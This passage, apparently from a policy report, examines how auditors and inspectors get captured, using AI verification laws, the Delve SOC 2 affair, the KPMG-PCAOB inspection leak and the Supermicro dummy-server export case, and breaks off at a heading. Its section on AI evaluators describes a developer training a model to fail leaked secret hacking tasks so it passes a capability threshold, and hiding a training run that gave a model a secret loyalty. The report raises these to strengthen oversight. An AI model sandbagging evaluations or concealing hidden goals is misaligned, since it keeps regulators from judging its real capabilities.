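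This addresses recruitment more directly than the FRONTIER Act does, and it protects a junior auditor who notices that a senior colleague is too friendly with the client. However, the ban on job talks lasts only as long as the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating with the client days after signing a favourable report. The prospect of a job could influence the audit even if nobody had discussed it, provided that people in the industry know cooperative auditors tend to get hired. A waiting period of a year or two would make that prospect much less valuable.

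Developers would still typically select and pay their verifiers under the federal, Californian and Connecticut models, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to the laws for a different reason, warning of a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

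The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers concerning third-party auditing. California's ban on job talks might survive because it binds auditors rather than developers, but a court would probably have to settle the question.

### Connecticut's small pilot

Connecticut is trying the idea on a much smaller scale, in a pilot programme for which its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A public policy institute will evaluate the results and make recommendations. The pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI. Legislators have already replaced the original provision with a substantially similar one in *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

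Companies can choose whether to take part. The Institute for Law and AI says certification would help them in court without fully shielding them from liability. This benefit is smaller than the immunity in California's 2025 bill, so the incentive to corrupt a verifier is smaller too. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and the public may never learn why.

The department controls who enters the market, but companies can still look for a lenient verifier among the five it has approved. The pilot could produce good evidence on how much this matters. For example, the evaluators could ask two verifiers to assess the same product separately and check whether the one the company chose was more lenient. Surveying only participants' satisfaction would reveal little, because a company and a verifier that had colluded would probably both report being satisfied.

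### What it would take to resist deception

Requiring verification by law does not settle how much a favourable report proves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that can express this. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, AAL-2 covers the whole organisation, and only at AAL-4 can auditors rule out "materially significant deception" by the company.

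That phrase sets a high standard, but it covers only lies big enough to change the conclusion, so a developer could still exaggerate how often its safety committee met. It also describes what the auditor can conclude from the evidence, not whether the auditor believes the company's staff are honest.

Suppose a developer wants to conceal a training run that gave a model a secret loyalty. At AAL-1, staff could simply not mention it. An auditor with access to the company's records of computing power might notice the missing chips, so staff would have to falsify those records too. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit of a leading developer, but such an audit might use several unconnected teams to compare the computing records with electricity use, interview engineers separately and arrive unannounced. The deception would then need so many people telling consistent stories that the auditors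 could reasonably conclude it had not happened.

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would probably work at roughly AAL-2. It would have a right to broad access and would examine the company's governance as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They also call for alternative ways of paying auditors, which could come sooner. A regulator could start collecting fees and passing them to verifiers fairly quickly, whereas secure testing environments may take years to develop.

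Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen an audit if something looked wrong. At present, Brundage and colleagues point out, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Such a developer can get a clean report from an honest auditor by leaving the worst problem outside the audit's scope.

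They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms and whose own staff have leaked inspection plans. Many of the proposal's contributors belong to organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical problems well, and their organisations would gain from a larger market for audits.

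### The Delve affair

A 2026 scandal over ordinary security certificates illustrates the risk of relying on checks that companies buy for themselves. Delve was a San Francisco startup that sold software for passing security audits quickly. In March, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused it of faking compliance, based partly on leaked audit reports. DeepDelver alleged that Delve had written auditors' conclusions in advance and that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

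A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which always cover security and may also cover confidentiality, privacy and a few other subjects. The company describes its controls, and an independent accounting firm examines them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

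To test a control on access to sensitive files, the auditor might sample 25 employees who left during the year and check when each lost access. The auditor might also pick some software changes and check whether a second person approved them. Business customers rarely do these tests themselves. They ask for the report and often accept it as proof that the controls exist.

Delve denied the accusations, saying that it was an automation platform and that only independent, licensed auditors issued reports. It described the pre-written material as templates that helped customers document their processes, and said that customers could use their own auditor. This defence has some merit, because SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording and two honest reports on similar startups will look alike. A template for describing a password policy is harmless, but the serious allegation is that auditors'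 conclusions were written before the auditors had looked at any evidence, which would make those conclusions worthless.

Within weeks, LiteLLM, a maker of widely used AI software that had obtained its certificates through Delve, suffered a malware attack and announced that it would get new certificates elsewhere. Even a sound SOC 2 report might not have prevented the attack. In early April, the startup investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve. Delve's leaders attributed the leak to a malicious attack, but apologised for falling short of their own standards and offered customers free new audits.

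If the accusations are true, the scheme needed no conventional bribe. The customer wanted a certificate quickly, Delve wanted the customer's business, and an auditor who depended on Delve for introductions would want more of them. All three would gain from a clean report, so none would benefit from asking awkward questions. The auditor's name on the report would still make it look as though separation of duties had worked.

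The same thing could happen around an IVO. The FRONTIER Act holds an IVO's subcontractors to the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO. Those rules would not cover a software company that the developer hires to prepare its evidence, even if the company also recommended which IVO to choose, because it is not the IVO's subcontractor. The regulations could also cover anyone who prepares evidence for an assessment or is paid for introducing developers to IVOs.

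The affair is also relevant to the security of model weights. The accusations were not about the leading AI developers, but those developers also offer SOC 2 reports to business customers, and the reports are much of the evidence outsiders have about a company's access controls. Even an honest report may not mention how many employees can approve copying the weights, because the company chooses and describes its own controls.

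### Making insurers carry the risk

The Institute for Law and AI objects to independent verification organisations because a developer that hires its own verifier will want a lenient one, and the verifier knows this. The Institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay claims out of its own capital, so it has a financial reason to assess the risk accurately and insist on safeguards.

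In a separate blog post, the Institute explains why insurers sometimes act as private regulators. Lower risk lets an insurer offer cheaper policies and win customers. Once it has sold a policy, each accident it prevents saves it money, which is why car insurers offer safety training and devices that monitor driving. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the older example of a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

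A bribed IVO suffers only if somebody discovers the bribe, whereas an insurer that overlooks a dangerous model loses money if the model causes an accident, even if nobody learns why the insurer was lenient.

A limit on the policy weakens the insurer's incentive to demand safety. Suppose an unsafe model has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the insurer covers the first $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million a year, while society's is $200 million. The insurer could demand a safer model, but it could also let the developer carry on and add $20 million to the premium, which might be a bargain for a leading developer. Insurance therefore works best for accidents the insurer could afford to pay for in full, which by definition excludes catastrophes.

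Insurers also need to know what they are insuring. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, points out that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price the risk but could not make customers reduce it. An insurer that relied on SOC 2 reports of the kind Delve's accuser described would be setting premiums based on false information.

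A developer could capture an insurer in several ways.

- It could bribe the person who inspects the company for the insurer. The insurer's capital is at stake, but the inspector's is not, so this is Tirole's problem of the bought supervisor again.
- It could rely on the insurer's own sales staff. An underwriter who earns a bonus on this year's premiums may have moved on before a rare disaster occurs.
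- It could set up an insurer that it owns. Large companies often use such "captive" insurers, and one that covered its owner's AI risks would leave the developer assessing itself.
- It could persuade legislators to set a low minimum for cover, which would make the whole requirement cheap to satisfy.

Cyber insurers often exclude attacks by states, so legislators would have to decide whether a mandatory insurance policy covers model weights stolen by an employee recruited by a foreign government. If it did not cover such theft, insurers would have little reason to demand protection against the most dangerous insiders.

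Some of the advocates have an interest in the outcome. Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), and Rajiv Dattani both work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. The company did not fund Trout's paper, and the argument about insurers' capital should be judged on its merits. Legislators should still discount confident forecasts from insurers about how well they would police their customers.

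Insurance and verification complement each other more than the debate between them suggests. An insurer needs someone who can examine a model, and an IVO needs a client who loses money if the examination is lax. If the law made the insurer choose and pay the IVO, the developer could no longer dismiss the IVO for being strict. The developer could still look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would risk its own money, up to the limit of the policy.

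## How inspection plans leaked from the US audit regulator to KPMG

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed American companies. It is the model for Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors". Between 2015 and 2017, three people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left gave KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, secret details of which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Two of them went to work for KPMG and the third asked for help getting a job there, but there is no sign that KPMG paid any of them a cash bribe.

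### Why inspectors need surprise

The PCAOB can check only some of a firm's audits. Its inspectors read the workpapers, the files in which auditors record what they tested and found, and question the staff who did the work. In the 2013 inspections they found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. Such a figure indicates the quality of the firm's other audits only if the firm treated them all alike. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*, the PCAOB keeps secret which audits it will inspect until shortly before an inspection, so that a firm cannot do extra work or alter the workpapers first.

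Suppose a firm has 100 files, of which 46 are deficient. The regulator will inspect ten, and the firm has time to clean up ten. If the firm has to guess which files will be inspected, it will clean up one of them on average, but with the list it can clean up all ten.

| What the firm knows | Inspected files it fixes | Deficient files the inspectors find | Deficient files left among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
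| Nothing | 1 | about 4 | about 41 |
| The ten are among 20 likely candidates | 5 | about 2 | about 41 |
| The full list | 10 | 0 | about 41 |

The firm does the same amount of work in each case, and its audits end up equally bad. The middle row matters because the PCAOB uses confidential criteria to choose many of the audits it inspects, so someone who knows the criteria can narrow down the candidates without seeing a list.

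### Three people and three lists

The fullest account is *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. KPMG admitted the facts in the order, but the findings do not bind the individuals named in it.

KPMG wanted better inspection results, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. On his last day at the PCAOB, Sweet copied his files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, he had lunch with David Middendorf, a senior partner responsible for audit quality, who asked whether a particular bank was on the list. Sweet indicated that it was. He later testified that Middendorf told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from and to be "completely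 loyal to KPMG and KPMG only". Within about a week, Sweet had sent the complete list to his new boss, Thomas Whittle.

The 2015 list arrived after KPMG had locked the workpapers of all but two of the audits, so it was of little use beyond helping staff prepare for the inspectors' questions. Sweet also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict which audits the inspectors would choose the next year.

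Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB. On his first day at KPMG, Sweet began lobbying the firm to hire her. While KPMG was considering her, she sent him a confidential document and told him about a cancelled inspection. KPMG made her an offer in July 2015.

Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, stayed at the PCAOB. In March 2016 he learned that he had not been promoted, and told a colleague that the PCAOB had "screwed" him. Later that month he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. In January 2017 he gave her a preliminary inspection list for that year, along with his résumé, and asked her to help him get a job at KPMG. He gave her the final list in February. By 2016 the PCAOB had assigned Wada to inspect a different firm, so he had no obvious need to know which KPMG audits his colleagues had chosen.

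### What KPMG did with them

When the 2016 list arrived, the auditors were still within the 45 days that professional rules gave them to finish assembling their files after issuing a report. Middendorf, Whittle and another partner, David Britt, had Sweet lead a new review of the papers for seven banks on the list. To hide the review's purpose, Britt told the partners responsible for 35 bank audits that it was routine and covered all 35. Reviewers proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to make.

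That year the inspectors did not criticize how KPMG checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, a longstanding weakness in its audits. The PCAOB marked two of the reviewed audits as so good that it wanted to know how KPMG had done it. According to the SEC, Whittle worried that without another list the following year, the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

After the leak came out, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them. Ten is a small sample, but advance warning is by far the most likely reason for the contrast. The replacement inspections worked much like Gujarat's back-checks, because they examined work the firm had not had a chance to prepare.

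The people running this scheme were in charge of KPMG's quality control. Regulators had criticised the firm's inspection results, and improving them had become the quality control office's priority. Anyone at KPMG who found a suspicious file would normally have reported it to the people who had arranged the changes.

### How one partner ended it

In February 2017 Sweet warned a partner that one of her audits was on the list. The partner suspected where the information had come from and told her supervisor. The matter reached KPMG's lawyers, and the firm then reported it to the PCAOB. Middendorf had called the new list "too good not to use", but this time the firm stopped the scheme before anyone changed the relevant papers.

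Her report was unusual for the firm. The SEC found in the same investigation that KPMG auditors at every level had shared answers to internal training exams. Some had edited a web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. As with the missile officers at Malmstrom, many people knew, and nobody reported the sharing to the ethics hotline before KPMG began to investigate. The partner may have spoken up because a stolen list was much more serious than a shared exam answer, or because her own name was on the audit.

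### The penalties, and the convictions that courts threw out

In June 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for both the leak and the exam cheating, and to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). It also began locking its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing a report. The PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former vice chair of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

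In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it, but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States. Middendorf received a year and a day in prison and Wada nine months, according to *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec* from Latham & Watkins, which represented Wada. Britt, Sweet and Whittle pleaded guilty.

None of these convictions still stands. Wire fraud means cheating someone out of money or property, so prosecutors had to treat the inspection lists as the PCAOB's property. Two rulings undermined that argument, as Baker (2023) describes in *Second Circuit Opines on Scope of Supreme Court's Kelly Precedent*. The Supreme Court held in *Kelly v. United States* that a scheme to alter a regulatory choice is not a scheme to take the government's property. In *Blaszczak*, a case about leaked government information, a federal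 appeals court then held that advance knowledge of a planned regulation and its timing is not government property either.

Prosecutors conceded that, by this standard, they had not proved that the lists were property. In December 2023 the appeals court granted their request to send the cases back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Britt's conviction was thrown out the next month, and a judge said that it had "a fatal constitutional taint", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets Wire Fraud Conspiracy Conviction Expunged* (2024). The courts also cleared Sweet, Whittle and Holder. In Holder's case the judge also vacated her conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, even though *Blaszczak* had not affected that conviction, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

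The courts did not deny that the lists had leaked or that KPMG had used them, but under their rulings an official who leaks an inspection plan may not be committing fraud. A private AI evaluator's test questions might count as business property, which would make a prosecution easier. A government institute's testing schedule looks much more like the PCAOB's list. Legislators who want to deter such leaks would do better to make them a separate offence.

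### Why nobody needed a bribe

In the KPMG case, what Tirole calls a hidden transfer was an ordinary job. Sweet handed over the first list of planned inspections after he had joined KPMG, when his new superiors asked for it. Holder was already helping before KPMG offered her a job. Wada hoped for a job there and also had a grievance, but KPMG never hired him.

A job works well as a bribe because the company also has a legitimate reason to offer it. Former inspectors know what inspectors look for, and teaching that to auditors can improve audits. When a firm hires a former inspector, the regulator cannot tell from the hire alone whether the firm is paying for expertise or for confidential files.

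If Sweet had had to wait a year before joining KPMG, the 2015 list would have been worthless by the time he arrived, though the selection criteria might still have been useful. A waiting period would have done less to stop Wada, who still worked at the regulator. Restricting the list to staff who were going to inspect KPMG would probably have kept it from him.

### What an AI evaluator could leak

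AI evaluators hold similar secrets, and some would be more valuable to a developer than a list of bank audits was to KPMG.

| What the evaluator knows | How a developer could use it |
|---|---|
| Test questions | Train the model to fail or refuse those particular tasks |
| Timing of an inspection | Have a tamer version of the model ready, or tidy up the records |
| The threshold for concern | Weaken the model's score just enough to pass |
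| Draft findings | Fix only the flaws the evaluator noticed, or lobby against the report before it comes out |
| Results for a rival's unreleased model | Adjust its own release plans |

Suppose a regulator lets developers release a model only if it solves at most 30 of 100 secret hacking tasks, and one developer's model solves 40. If the developer knew the tasks and the limit, it could train the model to fail ten of the tasks it can solve. The model would then pass and be almost as good at hacking as before. The regulator could detect this by testing the model on 100 new tasks, because it would again solve about 40.

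An evaluator can also make a leak less useful by drawing the test tasks at random from a large pool only after the developer has frozen its model and handed over a digital fingerprint of it. A leak of the selected tasks would then come too late, just as KPMG could do little with the 2015 list because most of the files were already locked. A leak of the whole pool would still do damage, so the evaluator would have to guard the pool most carefully.

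METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI agents, has published unusually detailed rules on secrecy. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer made an unreleased model, what the model can do and when it will be evaluated. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even among themselves. Staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as betting on prediction markets or giving a revealing title to a calendar event that appears on a meeting-room display.

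These rules mostly protect developers' secrets. METR shares its own tasks and methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. This is reasonable for voluntary evaluations, since the developer provides the access and knows roughly when the tests will happen. If a law made the tests compulsory, the tasks would need the same protection as the models.

Evaluators also have information that developers' competitors would like to see. In its 2026 pilot, METR reviewed non-public information from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report on each, according to its law firm (Neal & Leroy, 2026). KPMG used this kind of information too. In 2016, when a partner was pitching for a Spanish bank's business, Sweet sent the partner the PCAOB's confidential criticisms of another firm's audit of a different Spanish bank.

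### How much people move, and what the rules say

There are prominent examples of people moving in both directions between AI developers and the bodies that test them, but nobody seems to publish a count. Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become chief technology officer of what is now the UK AI Security Institute (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). The head of the equivalent US institute under President Biden later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) follows such moves for the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

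The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has since changed its name again. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and dismissed him within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. If so, the White House applied a much stricter test than federal ethics law, which usually bars officials only temporarily from matters involving a former employer.

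The formal rules vary a good deal. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses extensive free access to the companies' models, which a company could in principle withdraw. Apollo Research, another evaluator, by contrast generally asks clients to pay a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). This raises the problems already described for private verifiers.

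| Organisation | Funding | Shares and other interests | Leaving for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations and some public money, none from AI companies | Reports disclose any conflict that METR could not remove | No waiting period in its public summary |
| Apollo Research | Fees from clients, never dependent on the result | Staff with a financial interest stay out of that evaluation | No waiting period in its published norms |
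| US centre (formerly CAISI) | Government | Federal law bars officials from matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings | Limits on contacting the government for a new employer, but no general ban on taking the job |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Published declaration for the chair | Civil service rules can impose a wait or other conditions |

US law also requires federal officials to recuse themselves from matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job. That rule resembles California's ban on job talks during an audit and would have covered a federal employee in Wada's position, but it depends on officials admitting to the talks.

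In Britain, the technology department, DSIT (2024), publishes registers of interests for board and committee members and for people whom ministers appoint directly. The registers include Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who was then the institute's chair. DSIT says he agreed measures with the department's top civil servant to manage possible conflicts. The registers do not cover the ordinary researchers who write the tests. Former ministers must seek advice before taking a new post. Rishi Sunak did so in 2025 before becoming an adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

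Rules about shares and jobs do not cover pressure from within a government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, citing two former officials, that the White House recently asked officials at the US centre to report to it informally. The centre has no permanent director. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring more money. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments, which makes its findings easier to soften because outsiders cannot read them.

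### Would a ban on movement work?

Forbidding evaluators from working for developers, and perhaps the reverse, would be the simplest response to the KPMG case, but it could leave overseers with hardly anyone to hire. People learn how to test a frontier model mostly by building or testing one, and few organisations do either. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, which suggests that METR is recruiting from the same small group. A young researcher who knew that two years at an evaluator would bar them from working for any developer might never apply. The ban would also keep out people like Leung, who know from the inside where a developer might hide a problem.

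Even a waiting period is expensive if the overseer has to pay people not to work. If ten specialists left an institute each year and each received $400,000 for a year away from the industry, the cost would be $4 million a year. The US centre's whole budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The objection is strong against a ban but much weaker against narrower rules. Such rules could cut off an evaluator's access to a developer's files on the day job talks begin, and bar the evaluator for a year from joining only those companies they had personally assessed. The length of the wait should depend on how long the confidential information stays useful. A testing schedule is stale within months, while a pool of reusable test questions may stay valuable for years, which is a reason to replace the questions regularly. Stopping departing staff from copying files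 is a much smaller burden than a waiting period, and it might have kept Sweet from taking the first list.

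## The Supermicro case: dummy servers, a "friendly" auditor and export inspections

Prosecutors accuse three people connected to Supermicro, a Californian maker of servers for AI data centres, of showing inspectors fake servers after the real ones had gone to China. One of the three has pleaded guilty, and another, a cofounder of the company, denies the charges. The alleged scheme was cruder than the one at KPMG, where partners wanted to know which files the inspectors would open.

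### The rule and the people who check it

The US Department of Commerce has controlled exports of advanced AI chips and computers that contain them since October 2022, according to Gerut's *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (2026). Anyone sending them to China or Hong Kong needs a licence, even if they go through a third country first. Gizmodo notes that in December 2025 the US began to license sales of some less powerful Nvidia chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

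A customs officer can read the destination on a crate but cannot know where the buyer will later send it. Two groups are supposed to find out. The seller's compliance team reviews each buyer before shipping and may audit the buyer's premises afterwards. Commerce officials can also visit and ask to see the machines, which is called a post-shipment verification. Both groups need the buyer to let them in, and the compliance team works for a company that wants the sale.

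These checks matter for overseeing AI as well as for trade policy, because several oversight proposals, including keeping records of who trains which models, depend on somebody knowing where the large stocks of chips are.

### What the indictment alleges

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw had cofounded Supermicro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment doesn't name Supermicro, but the company has confirmed that the case concerns people who worked for it.

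The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route by which servers reached China. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the US, then shipped them to its site in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

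Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a total that news reports often mistake for the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, including at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. According to Gerut's *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (2026), Company-1 became one of Supermicro's 15 biggest customers.

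### How each check allegedly failed

The first check was Supermicro's internal approval of each server allocation. To get that approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the final user.

Despite the paperwork, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds removed. Those steps could have been an order, an informal request or more false documents, and the difference will matter at trial.

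The next obstacle was an audit, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry it out. Chang is also said to have worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could access. A careful auditor would have asked where a little-known company was going to install billions of dollars' worth of servers, and prosecutors say that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

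Auditors might still ask to see the machines, so the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. The Justice Department has published photographs of some that it says were in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of servers had left for China. KION, a Californian broadcaster, quotes the indictment as saying that one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. If so, the entertainment was a hidden transfer of the kind Tirole describes.

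The last check was an inspection by the Commerce Department itself in December 2025. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker preparing for it by unboxing some of the same dummy servers, using a hair dryer to peel off and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether the officer believed it.

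### What Sun has admitted and Liaw denies

Sun first pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. The four counts are conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three charges announced in March. A judge is due to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (2026) notes that no cooperation agreement has been disclosed.

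Liaw pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* (Tom's Hardware). The trial was due to start on 2 November 2026 but was moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer told the court in June that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case and had still not appeared in court by October (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

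Sun's plea establishes that Sun conspired to break the export rules. It doesn't prove who else took part, and it is unclear from reports of the plea which details of the indictment Sun accepted. The relabelling and the false statements are allegations about Sun personally. The lifted holds, the "friendly" auditor and the leases are allegations about Liaw and Chang, neither of whom has admitted anything.

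### Was Supermicro deceived?

In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), Supermicro's chief executive wrote that the company appeared to have been "a victim of the elaborate schemes" of the three defendants, which had deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities. The dummy servers partly support this, since there would be little reason to build thousands of them to fool a compliance team that was part of the scheme. But a team that was willing to ignore the scheme might still want a passed audit on file, and the defendants allegedly reused the dummies to deceive the government.

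A board investigation led by two independent directors, with an outside law firm and forensic accountants, reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the investigators found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged smuggling. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had left the company. Supermicro dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, and published few details of the findings.

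An earlier board investigation gives reason to be careful with that result. In 2024, it also found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get round export controls, although the alleged scheme was already running. One director led the investigation and examined 11 export transactions that the accounting firm EY had raised before it resigned as Supermicro's auditor, saying it could no longer rely on what management and the board's audit committee told it. A review of those transactions could clear them but provides very little evidence about other customers, and the public accounts don't show whether any of the 11 involved Company-1.

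EY resigned over Supermicro's accounts and governance, and its resignation is not evidence of smuggling. But it shows that even an auditor's strongest protest may achieve little. Supermicro hired a replacement within about a month, and its directors soon declared that the facts did not support EY's decision.

### The Taiwanese case

In a separate case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 over the alleged illegal export of newer chips, Nvidia's B300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* (2026), which relies on the trade newspaper Digitimes.

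Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary reportedly sold B300 systems only to buyers on an approved list, who had to promise not to resell them to banned customers. An order of eight or more servers triggered a joint site inspection by the two companies. A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech got onto the list and declared that it would install 130 servers in Taiwan. Albatron Technology, a distributor, placed the order on its behalf, which reportedly kept Supermicro from examining where the servers were going.

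An inspection rule binds the companies that sign the contract, and adding a distributor changes which companies those are, so even an order 16 times the threshold, which should have been the easiest kind to catch, can be missed. Prosecutors also face a legal difficulty because re-exporting chips to China is not in itself a crime under Taiwanese law (Zafar, 2026, *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices*). An American rule that depends on a foreign buyer's promise may therefore have no local law to support it.

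Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company to which Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025. *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026) reports that investigators are asking how Supermicro hardware reached China, though Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer. In early October, prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. Nvidia had called reports of such schemes "far-fetched" in December 2025.

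### A compliance team that sales could overrule

The think tank FDD (2026) called the Supermicro indictment a major success for law enforcement. It was, but it came after the sale of $2.5 billion of servers, and Supermicro's own staff had apparently been suspicious much earlier. If the indictment is right, the compliance team noticed the unusual orders, stopped shipments and asked for audits, but lacked the power to keep the shipments stopped.

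Supermicro separated duties by having one department sell servers and another approve the exports, but Liaw's position gave him influence over both. A compliance officer who insisted on holding an export would have been refusing Liaw, a founder who ran business development, owned 2.6% of the company with his spouse, and sat on the board that oversaw the compliance department. Companies seldom shield compliance staff from founders the way the Air Force shields missile crews from visiting commanders.

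The arrangement after the arrests is only partly better. DeAnna Luna, the new acting chief compliance officer, reports to the general counsel, Yitai Hu, who reports to the chief executive. Hu and Luna were also to lead a review of the export compliance programme that they run. Their findings go to the independent directors, which helps, but the chief executive can still give Luna instructions through Hu.

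A stricter rule would bar anyone whose pay or reputation depends on a sale from lifting a hold on it or having any say in who audits the buyer. Salespeople would still need a way to contest mistaken holds, since most large orders are presumably honest and a delay can lose a customer. They could complain to an independent director, who would record the reason for any release. The seller could also be required to tell the Commerce Department each time it lifts a hold. If a company released several shipments to the same fast-growing buyer, officials would then know to visit that buyer first. This depends on the seller's staff filing the reports, so executives should not be able to edit the log of holds.

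### What would have caught the dummies

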